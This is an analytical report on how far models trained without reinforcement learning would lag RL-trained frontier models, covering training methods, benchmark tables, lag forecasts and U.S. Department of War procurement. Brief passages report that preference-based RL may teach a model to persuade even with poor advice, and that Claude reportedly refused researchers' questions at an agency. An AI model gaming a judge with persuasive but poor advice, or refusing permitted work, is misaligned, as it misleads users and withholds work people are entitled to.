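Developers could also remove the clean checkpoint by bringing rewards into pretraining. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement pre-training, in which the model reads the start of a passage, writes out its reasoning about what comes next and then predicts it. The model earns a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the actual text and 0 if it doesn't, so almost any document can be used for this training. Training uses GRPO to compare eight attempts at each position.

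Dong and colleagues tried this on a 14-billion-parameter model, using the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly.

| Version | Easy positions | Medium positions | Hard positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
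| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The starting model did very badly when asked to reason first, so much of the training must have gone into teaching it how to approach the task at all. After training, reasoning first beat direct prediction by three to four points. The trained model also improved on the starting model's scores on other tests, from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on 200 reasoning questions. It kept a similar lead on the reasoning questions after both models had further RL.

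Despite its name, the method was applied after ordinary pretraining in this experiment. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a pretrained model that had also learned from R1's reasoning. The compute required is a major obstacle to replacing ordinary pretraining with this method. If the model made eight attempts at each token of text, and each attempt took 1,000 tokens, it would have to generate 8,000 tokens to learn from one. Covering MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion tokens would mean generating 2.4 × 10^17. A developer would be more likely to apply the method to a small selection of difficult text near the end of training, and could save the weights just before doing so.

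The reward also discourages accurate probabilities. Suppose the next word is "steps" 60% of the time and "examples" 40% of the time. Ordinary pretraining penalises the model least when it gives exactly those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for each correct guess, a model that guesses the two words in those proportions averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always guesses "steps" averages 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards a single confident answer, even though its only task is prediction. Dong and colleagues report how often the model was right, but not whether its probabilities were reliable, so anyone who wanted to use it for forecasting would need to check that.

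*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on how early in pretraining RL can be useful. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained one model with RL alone, one with SFT on reference solutions, and one with SFT followed by RL.

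After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. RL alone also raised pass@32, whereas RL after SFT slightly lowered it. This supports the view that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve, at least when the model hasn't first been trained on solutions to the same questions.

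Early RL did less well on the harder, competition-level MATH benchmark, where it improved the checkpoints by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT. It was also unreliable. The 18% result comes from the best of four runs that differed only in their random seeds, and between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens some runs brought no improvement. Good and bad runs could have almost identical training rewards, so a developer could not have told them apart by reward alone. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 5 to 64 generally made little difference to final scores.

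These results give developers little reason to abandon a long stage of pure prediction. The RL runs in this experiment branched off from saved checkpoints, so the original prediction-only run stayed intact to the end. The researchers note that other methods for applying RL to pretraining data also often start from a model that has already learned by next-token prediction. Clean checkpoints, meaning those trained only on prediction, would be at risk if a recipe alternated between prediction and reward throughout training. If a developer introduced rewards a fifth of the way through, its last clean checkpoint would have been trained on only a fifth of the text. Getting a full-strength predictor would then mean paying for a second pretraining run.

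## Why fast and non-reasoning variants are not non-RL models

Many chatbots offer a model labeled "instant", "fast" or "non-thinking", which answers without a long chain of thought. These labels describe how the model answers, not whether its developer trained it with RL. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), for example, describes GPT-5.2 Instant as "the model without reasoning steps". To make a fast model, a developer can limit the thinking of an RL-trained model, reward short answers, train the model to imitate RL-trained teachers, or use RL from human preferences alone. Only imitation can avoid training the model itself on reward, and the imitated skills still come from the teachers' RL.

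### Turning the thinking off

"Instant" is now one of four thinking levels on a slider in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the levels as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, and GPT-6 Sol powers them all. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 the same four levels. The slider apparently controls how long the model reasons and doesn't switch to weights from before RL. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the previous generation, OpenAI says its reasoning models learn to reason through RL.

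GPT-5.5 Instant also seems to be a reasoning model with a limit on its thinking, despite its separate name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), users get it at a low level of reasoning effort. OpenAI tested the model's hacking skills at a much higher level, where it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking but was well behind GPT-5.5 Thinking, especially on long tasks. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. The model must have learned to use long reasoning at some point, almost certainly through RL.

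Quick replies aren't good evidence of how a model works either. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* reports that GPT-6 can start answering while it is still reasoning.

Some reasoning models let users turn thinking off, but they still compute their short answers with the same weights that RL changed. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares Kimi K2 with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B-A22B, all with thinking turned off. All four can reason at length, so their "non-thinking" scores come from reasoning models. Epoch AI lists an earlier Claude model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among those that learned to solve complex problems through RL.

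Turning thinking off may still remove much of what RL added. In Ord's comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.6 at equal answer length. But Sonnet 3.6 was a finished assistant, almost certainly trained with RL from human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained only to predict text would have done.

### Rewarding short answers

A developer can also use RL to keep a model's thinking brief. Cursor calls Composer 1.5 a thinking model and says it was trained to answer easy problems with minimal thinking and to keep thinking about hard ones until it finds a satisfying answer. Someone who asked it only easy questions might never notice that its post-training used more compute than its pretraining.

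Kimi K2 is a clearer case because Moonshot markets it as a non-thinking model. Its training included a large RL stage, with checkable problems in mathematics, science, logic and coding, and a judge model that looked for unsupported factual claims. As with GRPO, the training software compares several answers to each problem, but here it adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this quantity:

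[r − r̄ − τ × log(p_new / p_old)]²

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities the model gives the answer before and after the update. The quantity is zero when log(p_new / p_old) equals (r − r̄) / τ, so training pushes the model towards answers with above-average rewards. A larger τ makes the changes in probability smaller.

RL often makes answers longer, but it can also train a model to be brief. Moonshot's team thought the extra length often did not justify the extra computation outside reasoning tasks, so they set a length limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it. Suppose a model makes three attempts that would all reach the right answer, but one is too long. If the short attempts each get a reward of 1 and the long one gets 0, the average reward is 0.67. With the regularization parameter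 τ set to 1, the update aims to make each short answer about 1.4 times as likely and the long one about half as likely.

A non-thinking model can also reason at length within its answer. In most of Moonshot's tests, Kimi K2 could write up to 8,192 tokens, more than the 6,500 that Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained model averaged on AIME. Under that limit, K2 scored 49.5% on AIME 2025.

### Learning from RL-trained teachers

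Distillation lets a developer transfer skills that other models gained through RL. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an elaborate version called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

1. The team fine-tuned its base model on millions of example answers written by its own specialist models, some with thinking and some without. This produced the student.
2. The team trained a set of teachers, mainly through RL, each in one area such as mathematics, coding or web search.
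3. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. The training software makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The score for each token is:

advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage from the final result

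If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, the first term is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities were reversed, it would be −1.1. Each token gets its own score, so a 1,000-token answer provides 1,000 scores, whereas a pass-or-fail reward provides one. The second term, weighted by α, rewards the student for getting the right result.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
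|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 (RL) | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 (RL) | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 (RL) | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |

The student roughly matched its teachers in mathematics and coding. It got worse at creative writing and remained well behind the best teacher at web search.

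Before step 3, the student had apparently received only SFT after pretraining, so it would count as a non-RL model under the loose definition. It already scored 89.3% on AIME 2025, while the base model scored 35.3% on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The two tests used different prompts and problems, but much of the improvement probably came from imitating the specialists.

The finished model is an RL model. Xiaomi's team describes the distillation itself as a form of RL, and by default the distillation also rewards correct results. Without that reward (α = 0), one could argue that the student was only imitating its teachers, but it would still be learning from scores on its own attempts. The model is fast partly because it uses only 15 billion of its 309 billion parameters for each token, and partly because it can draft several tokens at once and then check them together, so the "Flash"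 in its name doesn't mean that Xiaomi left out RL.

Outsiders sometimes have to infer distillation from test scores. Grok 3's non-reasoning model did well on AIME 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that xAI had trained it on the outputs of reasoning models. This is plausible, but the score alone isn't enough to establish which method xAI used. Kimi K2, which was itself trained with RL, also did well on AIME without extended thinking. Good pretraining data may explain part of such a score too, since K2's base model got 31.6% on the 2024 and 2025 problems in Xiaomi's tests. A high score is still a reason to doubt that a model learned only from human-written text.

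### Human preferences without long reasoning

A model with no reasoning mode can still have been trained with RL from human feedback, as the original GPT-4 was. Epoch AI notes that such models gained little from prompts to think for longer.

Kimi K2's training included a newer form of preference learning. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several answers, then acted as a critic, comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The critic first learned to judge from collections of preferences, and Moonshot kept updating it with results from problems with checkable answers. People seem to like the finished model. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

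For someone seeking impartial advice, this kind of RL may be more worrying than RL on mathematics. A mathematical answer is rewarded for being correct, but a policy memo only has to look good to a judge, so the model may learn to be persuasive even when its advice is poor.

### How leaderboards mislead

Leaderboards often separate reasoning from non-reasoning models, but the best non-reasoning score is usually too high an estimate of what a predictor can do, as different versions of Kimi K2 show. The first two columns of scores come from *Kimi K2*, and the last comes from Xiaomi's tests of a later reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

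| Test | K2 Base | K2, non-thinking | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 83.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1 | 75.1 | 84.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.2 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 35.3 | 31.0 | Not reported |

On GPQA Diamond, the non-thinking model scores about 9 points below K2 Thinking, but the base model scores 36 points below it. Anyone who mistook the non-thinking model for a model trained without RL would conclude that skipping RL lowers the score only a little.

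These figures also exaggerate the effect of RL. The base model was at a disadvantage on GPQA because Moonshot's team scored it by the probability it gave each answer, without letting it write out its reasoning. Some of the finished model's improvement came from SFT, which a non-RL model can also have. A well-made non-RL model would probably score between the first two columns. The base model beat the non-thinking one on SimpleQA, so a leaderboard might understate a predictor's knowledge of facts.

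### A test for model cards

A model card or system card is a developer's public description of a model. Three questions can help a reader decide whether it describes a non-RL model:

1. **Which stages used rewards?** Relevant terms include reinforcement learning, reward model, verifier, preference optimisation and GRPO. An adjustable level of reasoning effort is strong indirect evidence of RL.
2. **What did the model learn from other models?** The card may mention distillation, synthetic data or reasoning traces. It matters whether the models that produced them had been through RL.
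3. **What does the card leave out?** If it doesn't mention RL, the answer to the first question is "unknown", not "none".

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) covers data sources and filtering but doesn't mention RL, distillation or reasoning effort. The training section of the GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't mention them either, though later sections show that the model has several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI does mention grading during RL for GPT-6 Astra, and the company is unlikely to have skipped RL only for its Instant models.

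Terms and product names can mislead. The GPT-5.5 Instant card says that OpenAI runs safety tests on "the base model", but this means the finished model without external safeguards. One product name may also cover more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats but kept a different version in its Work and Codex products.

| Model | Trained on rewards? | Trained on other models' output? | What the developer leaves out |
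|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Base | No | Yes, some pretraining text | Which model wrote that text |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes, also SFT answers | How many answers came from RL-trained models |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Yes | Yes, SFT answers and teachers' probabilities | How it trained the models that wrote the SFT answers |
| Composer 1.5 | Yes | Not stated | Which base model it started from |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Almost certainly | Not stated | The training method |
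| GPT-5.3 Instant | Probably | Not stated | The training method |

Only Kimi K2 Base passes, and only under the loose definition, because Moonshot used a language model to rewrite some of the pretraining text. The team did this because it worked better than repeating the original text. An early version of K2 scored 28.9% on SimpleQA after training once on ten rewritten copies of a set of documents, compared with 23.8% after training ten times on the originals.

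## How far behind a non-RL model falls, and how fast

Nearly every model on public leaderboards was trained with some kind of RL, so estimates of how far non-RL models lag rely on substitutes, mostly chat models that weren't trained to reason at length. These estimates suggest that a non-RL tier would fall roughly three to seven months further behind the best models each year, even if its developer kept updating it. The lag is smallest in factual knowledge and largest in mathematics and long software tasks.

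### A formula for the lag

Suppose the best models gain F points a year on some index of ability and the non-RL tier gains S. If the tier starts G points behind, then after t years:

lag in years = (G + (F − S) × t) / F

The numerator is the gap in points, and dividing it by F gives the time the best models took to gain that many points. The lag therefore grows by 1 − S/F years each year. A model that nobody updates has S = 0, so it falls another year behind every year. The lag stays constant for a tier that improves as fast as the best models.

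The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If a non-RL tier improved at half the recent rate, it would gain 7.5 points a year while the best models gained 15. The best models would gain that 7.5-point difference in six months, so the non-RL tier would fall another six months behind every year.

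Measuring the lag in months rather than points avoids the problem of uneven spacing on the scale. A step from 130 to 140 may not represent the same increase in ability as a step from 150 to 160, because the spacing depends on how Epoch AI fits the scores. The date when the best models passed a given level stays the same even if the scale is stretched. F and S do depend on the spacing, so a forecast of the lag is less reliable than a measurement of it.

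### How fast the two groups have improved

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models in an analysis of data from September 2026. The best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At those rates, non-reasoning models fall about seven months further behind each year.

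However, the slower rate is an average of two different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the best non-reasoning model a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. In the following year the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The first year may look flat partly because of measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. But if 11 points a year is closer to the rate non-reasoning models can sustain, the lag grows much more slowly.

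| Case | F | S | Lag added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops updating the tier | 14 | 0 | 12 months |
| Epoch AI's fitted trends | 14 | 6 | 7 months |
| Tier improves at half the recent rate | 15 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| Non-reasoning models' last measured year | 14 | 11 | 2.5 months |
| Tier keeps pace | 14 | 14 | None |

Neither value of S comes from true non-RL models. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 both had RL from human feedback, and some later models in the series may have learned from reasoning models' outputs. The series also ends in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model for simplicity. One of those, Kimi K2, answers without extended thinking and scored 140.6 in July 2025, three points above GPT-4.5. This suggests that models can still improve without long reasoning, but K2's training included a large RL stage.

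It is also unclear how much of the faster progress since 2024 comes from RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and checking its predictions of later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well. Developers increased RL, the length of models' reasoning and the compute used per answer at around the same time, so the fit can't separate their effects.

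Reasoning alone does not easily explain the timing of the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in the length of tasks that models can complete to February or March 2024, and several models without built-in chain of thought were already on that faster trend. If some other improvement sped up all models, a non-RL tier would benefit too, and S would be higher than 6.

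F could also fall. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of compute spending. If the best models gained only 10 points a year and the non-RL tier still gained 6, the lag would grow by about five months a year.

### From GPT-4o to o1

Comparing two models built on the same pretrained weights is a more direct way to estimate what RL adds. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) says that OpenAI built GPT-4o and o1 on the same base. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4o scored 128.8 and o1 scored 142.7. The 13.9-point gap is about a year of progress at the recent rate, or more than two years at the rate Epoch AI fitted to non-reasoning models.

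GPT-4o's lag was shorter in calendar time. The model was the best in the index when it came out in May 2024, and o1 followed seven months later, so the first jump in ability from RL arrived faster than expected from the trend alone.

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 is only a proxy for comparing non-RL and RL-trained models. GPT-4o had RL from human feedback, and a model without it might score lower, though SFT could probably teach much of what a model needs to score well on these tests. Some of o1's lead comes from using far more compute on each answer. Repeated sampling or the other methods for getting reasoning from a base model would narrow the gap without changing how either model was trained. The gap could be as small as 10 points or as large as 20 if we take opposite ends of the scores' 90% intervals.

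Two other pairs have smaller gaps. DeepSeek built R1 on the base of DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba released the two Qwen3 models on the same day in July 2025.

| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gap in points | Progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 6 months |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 | 5 months |

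These gaps may understate the distance from a base model, because the models in the left-hand column are finished assistants.

Further training can keep widening the gap between models with and without RL, even when they share a base. Kourabi and Patel credit post-training and RL alone for OpenAI's progress over the 18 months, through to the GPT-5 series, in which it reused GPT-4o's base. GPT-5 scored 150, 21 points above the original GPT-4o. If they are right, a non-RL model made from that base would have fallen behind month by month despite having the same pretraining as the leading model.

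Kourabi and Patel think the post-training of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining, yet the model had the highest score in the index when it was released in March 2025. So a company could lead at that time with very little RL compute if its pretraining was good. But a small amount of RL can have a large effect, so this doesn't show that Google could have left it out.

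### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known attempt to improve a model mainly through more pretraining. OpenAI didn't disclose its size, but Fortune (2025) cites outside estimates of 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as a model that doesn't think before it answers. OpenAI still trained it with SFT, RL from human feedback and data derived from smaller models, so it isn't a non-RL model.

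GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 9 points above the original GPT-4o. It was 5 points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier, and 9.4 below o3, which followed in April. Extra pretraining therefore closed almost two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but at a much larger scale.

The results varied widely by subject. OpenAI published these percentages, with o3-mini running at high reasoning effort:

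| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

o3-mini is a small model, which probably explains much of its poor factual recall. o1 is a fairer comparison, and it got 47% on SimpleQA, still 15 points below GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also made things up less often. Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, gives hallucination rates of 37% for GPT-4.5, 44% for o1 and 62% for GPT-4o.

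GPT-4.5 beats o3-mini on one of the two coding tests in the table and loses to it on the other. On a third, Aider's test of coding in several languages, Willison reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45%, about twice GPT-4o's score, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% and o3-mini 60%. DeepSeek-V3's result shows that a developer could match GPT-4.5 at some coding work with a smaller model that doesn't use a long chain of thought.

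The results for training by imitation are more hopeful. The version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash that had apparently received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored 67.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, far above GPT-4.5's 38%, although Xiaomi and OpenAI ran their tests separately.

Imitation also changes the forecast. If a developer trained a new student on each generation of RL-trained teachers, and each student ended up about the same distance behind, S would equal F and the lag would stop growing. However, these students wouldn't count as non-RL models under the strict definition.

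### Knowledge and long tasks

The gap in knowledge should grow more slowly than the gap in mathematics, because RL works best where a program can easily check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these consist mainly of mathematics and programming, and it warns that harder-to-check tasks may not have improved as quickly. Its fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting on which developers have not focused their RL. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

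A good forecaster has to know the relevant facts, weigh them and give a reliable probability. SimpleQA tests only whether a model knows the facts. GPT-4.5's results suggest that a predictor could start with an advantage in knowledge, but they don't show whether it would use that knowledge better than a model that can reason for longer.

A non-RL model is likely to do worst on long tasks that involve tools. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records how long people take to do the same work. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the point where that chance is 50%.

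METR measured a longer time horizon for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, but a shorter one than for o1 or the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version of Sonnet was also a non-reasoning model, and it scored 3 points below GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index. Extra pretraining thus helped GPT-4.5 less on long tasks than its general score would suggest. Since Sonnet had a longer time horizon than GPT-4.5 without long reasoning, other parts of training must matter too, perhaps practice at using tools.

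METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that they have grown about tenfold a year since 2024. The lag formula also works here if F and S are measured in doublings per year. Tenfold annual growth is 3.3 doublings, and 3.3-fold growth is 1.7. If a non-RL tier kept to the older pace, its lag would grow by 1 − 1.7/3.3 ≈ 0.48 years, or about six months, every year.

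That is close to the figure from the index, but it makes a large difference to the work a model can do. Suppose both kinds of model start with a horizon of one hour. Two years later, the best model could handle tasks of about 100 hours and the non-RL model tasks of about 11 hours. The non-RL model would be only a year behind, but a two-week project would be far too long for it.

These estimates are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the confidence intervals very wide and says the choice of tasks has a very large effect on the results. Most of the reasonable alternative calculations it considers also lower recent 50% horizons, which would make both the best models' growth and the lag somewhat smaller.

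### A growing lag and a fixed need

A growing lag doesn't by itself make a model less useful. If a job needs a certain level of ability, a model at that level can keep doing it however far the best models move ahead. For such a job, the important question is when non-RL models reach that level.

The table applies the rates above to a hypothetical line of models that starts from GPT-4.5's score in February 2025. It uses Epoch AI's trend line for the best models.

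| Index level needed | Best models | Tier gaining 6 points a year | Tier gaining 11 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | August 2025 | March 2027 | April 2026 |
| 160 | April 2026 | November 2028 | March 2027 |

As the required level rises from 150 to 160, the wait for the tier grows from about 20 months to 31 at the slower rate, and from 8 months to 11 at the faster rate. Someone who needs GPT-5's level of ability would eventually get it at either rate, but someone who needs the latest abilities would wait longer with each generation.

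A model can be months behind on the index and still score almost as well on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which converts an index value into an expected score. Suppose a model at 135 scores 50% on a test, and each further point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.35. A model at 150 would score about 99%, and a model at 162 would score almost 100%. The 12-point gap between them represents ten months of progress, but a user who only needs a model to pass that test would hardly notice it.

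The open model DeepSeek-R1 arrived in January 2025, one month after o1 became the first model to pass R1's level on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3, also open, arrived in July 2026, four months after GPT-5.4 Pro had passed K3's level. R1 was therefore closer to the best models of its day. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but if it is even roughly right, reaching a useful level of capability mattered more than staying close to the leader.

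For some work, however, a fixed level of ability loses value as frontier models improve. A bank has to find flaws in its software before attackers who may have the newest models. A trading firm competes with rivals who can upgrade, and an adviser that checks a more capable agent's plans has to understand them.

### Open-weight models as a yardstick

People already rely on models that trail the best. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the leading open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones on its index. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The lag looks longer when calculated from scores, because the recent average gap is 8 points, which the best models would take about seven months to gain at their usual rate.

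This is partly because the frontier moves in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the release of the first closed model to reach its score on a different index, from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but scored 9 points below Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2. The measured lag also depends on the index. On Epoch AI's, Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass GLM-5.2's level, seven months earlier.

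Other tests suggest that open models are more than four months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though it notes that faults at the companies hosting open models may inflate the private figures.

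GPT-4.5 trailed o3 by 9.4 points, only slightly more than the average open-weight gap. But if its successors had gained 6 points a year without long reasoning, they would have been about 16 months behind the trend by September 2026. At 11 points a year, they would have been just under ten months behind. A ten-month lag is close to what private tests imply for open models, but 16 months is much longer than users of open models now accept.

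Open-weight models are an imperfect guide to what people would tolerate from a non-RL tier. Customers can run open-weight models on their own machines, and may accept several months of lag in exchange. These models are also trained with RL, and their developers have kept the lag fairly steady by adopting the leaders' training methods, which by definition isn't an option for a non-RL tier.

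## What government and national-security buyers choose

Users of open-weight models accept some lag in exchange for control, but the argument for obsolescence depends on the assumption that anyone with a high-stakes problem will insist on the strongest model available. The U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, is a good test of that assumption because it has put many of its requirements in writing. In its main orders and announcements, the department asks for the newest models and for agents, and never for a model that only predicts. But in 2026 it expelled a leading developer from its supply chain in a dispute over who decides what a model may do.

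### Contracts and orders since 2025

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" using the most advanced models from American companies. All four companies use RL in their leading models, so choosing these suppliers largely meant choosing RL-trained models, though the announcement doesn't mention training.

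In December the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Google Cloud (2025) supplied the first one, a version of Gemini for 3 million civilian and military personnel. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said at the launch that there was "no prize for second place" in AI. The department later added Grok and ChatGPT. It describes Grok as having "deep-thinking inference" and three reasoning modes (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The military version of ChatGPT is mainly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Much of that work probably needs only a fixed level of ability, which a model some months behind the newest could supply.

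The Department of War's six-page AI strategy (2026), which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, is the clearest statement of what the department wants. It was one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He tells the CDAO to arrange with vendors for users to get the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

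The criterion covers delivery speed but not model performance, so a company that released a new non-RL model and delivered it within 30 days would technically meet it. But Hegseth also asks for the "latest and greatest" models, and the delays that worry him are much shorter than the time by which non-RL models lag the best ones. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models gain just over one point in 30 days, while a non-RL model 10 to 16 months behind would trail by 12 to 19 points.

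The strategy also sets up seven projects, two of them for agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Enterprise Agents covers office work. Another project, Ender's Foundry, is for simulation, where a predictor might be more useful because the task is to work out what an opponent would do. But a predictor would still need regular users, since Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission. A model that a few analysts consulted before rare but important decisions would do badly on usage.

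| Date | Purchase or order | Capability and speed | Agents | Security | Control of use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Agreements with four developers | Most advanced U.S. models | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil | "Frontier" models | Yes | Impact Level 5 | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| January 2026 | AI strategy | Latest models within 30 days | Yes | Faster authorisation | Any lawful use | No ideological "tuning" |

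Impact Level 5 is a security standard for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

### What buyers say about training

The strategy comes closest to specifying how a developer should train a model when it bans ideological "tuning". Hegseth objects to tuning that stops a model from giving "objectively truthful responses" and gives the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. Such benchmarks would test a model's answers, so an RL-trained model could pass them as easily as any other.

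The ban could even help a non-RL model, because developers often use RL from human feedback to shape a model's opinions and teach it what to refuse. But developers can also teach refusals through SFT, and a base model picks up opinions from its training text, so a buyer would still have to test a non-RL model for bias.

The Department of War excluded Anthropic partly on the ground that its model, Claude, might fail to cooperate during a military operation. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one of the department's two orders. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model once the department was running it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies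 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

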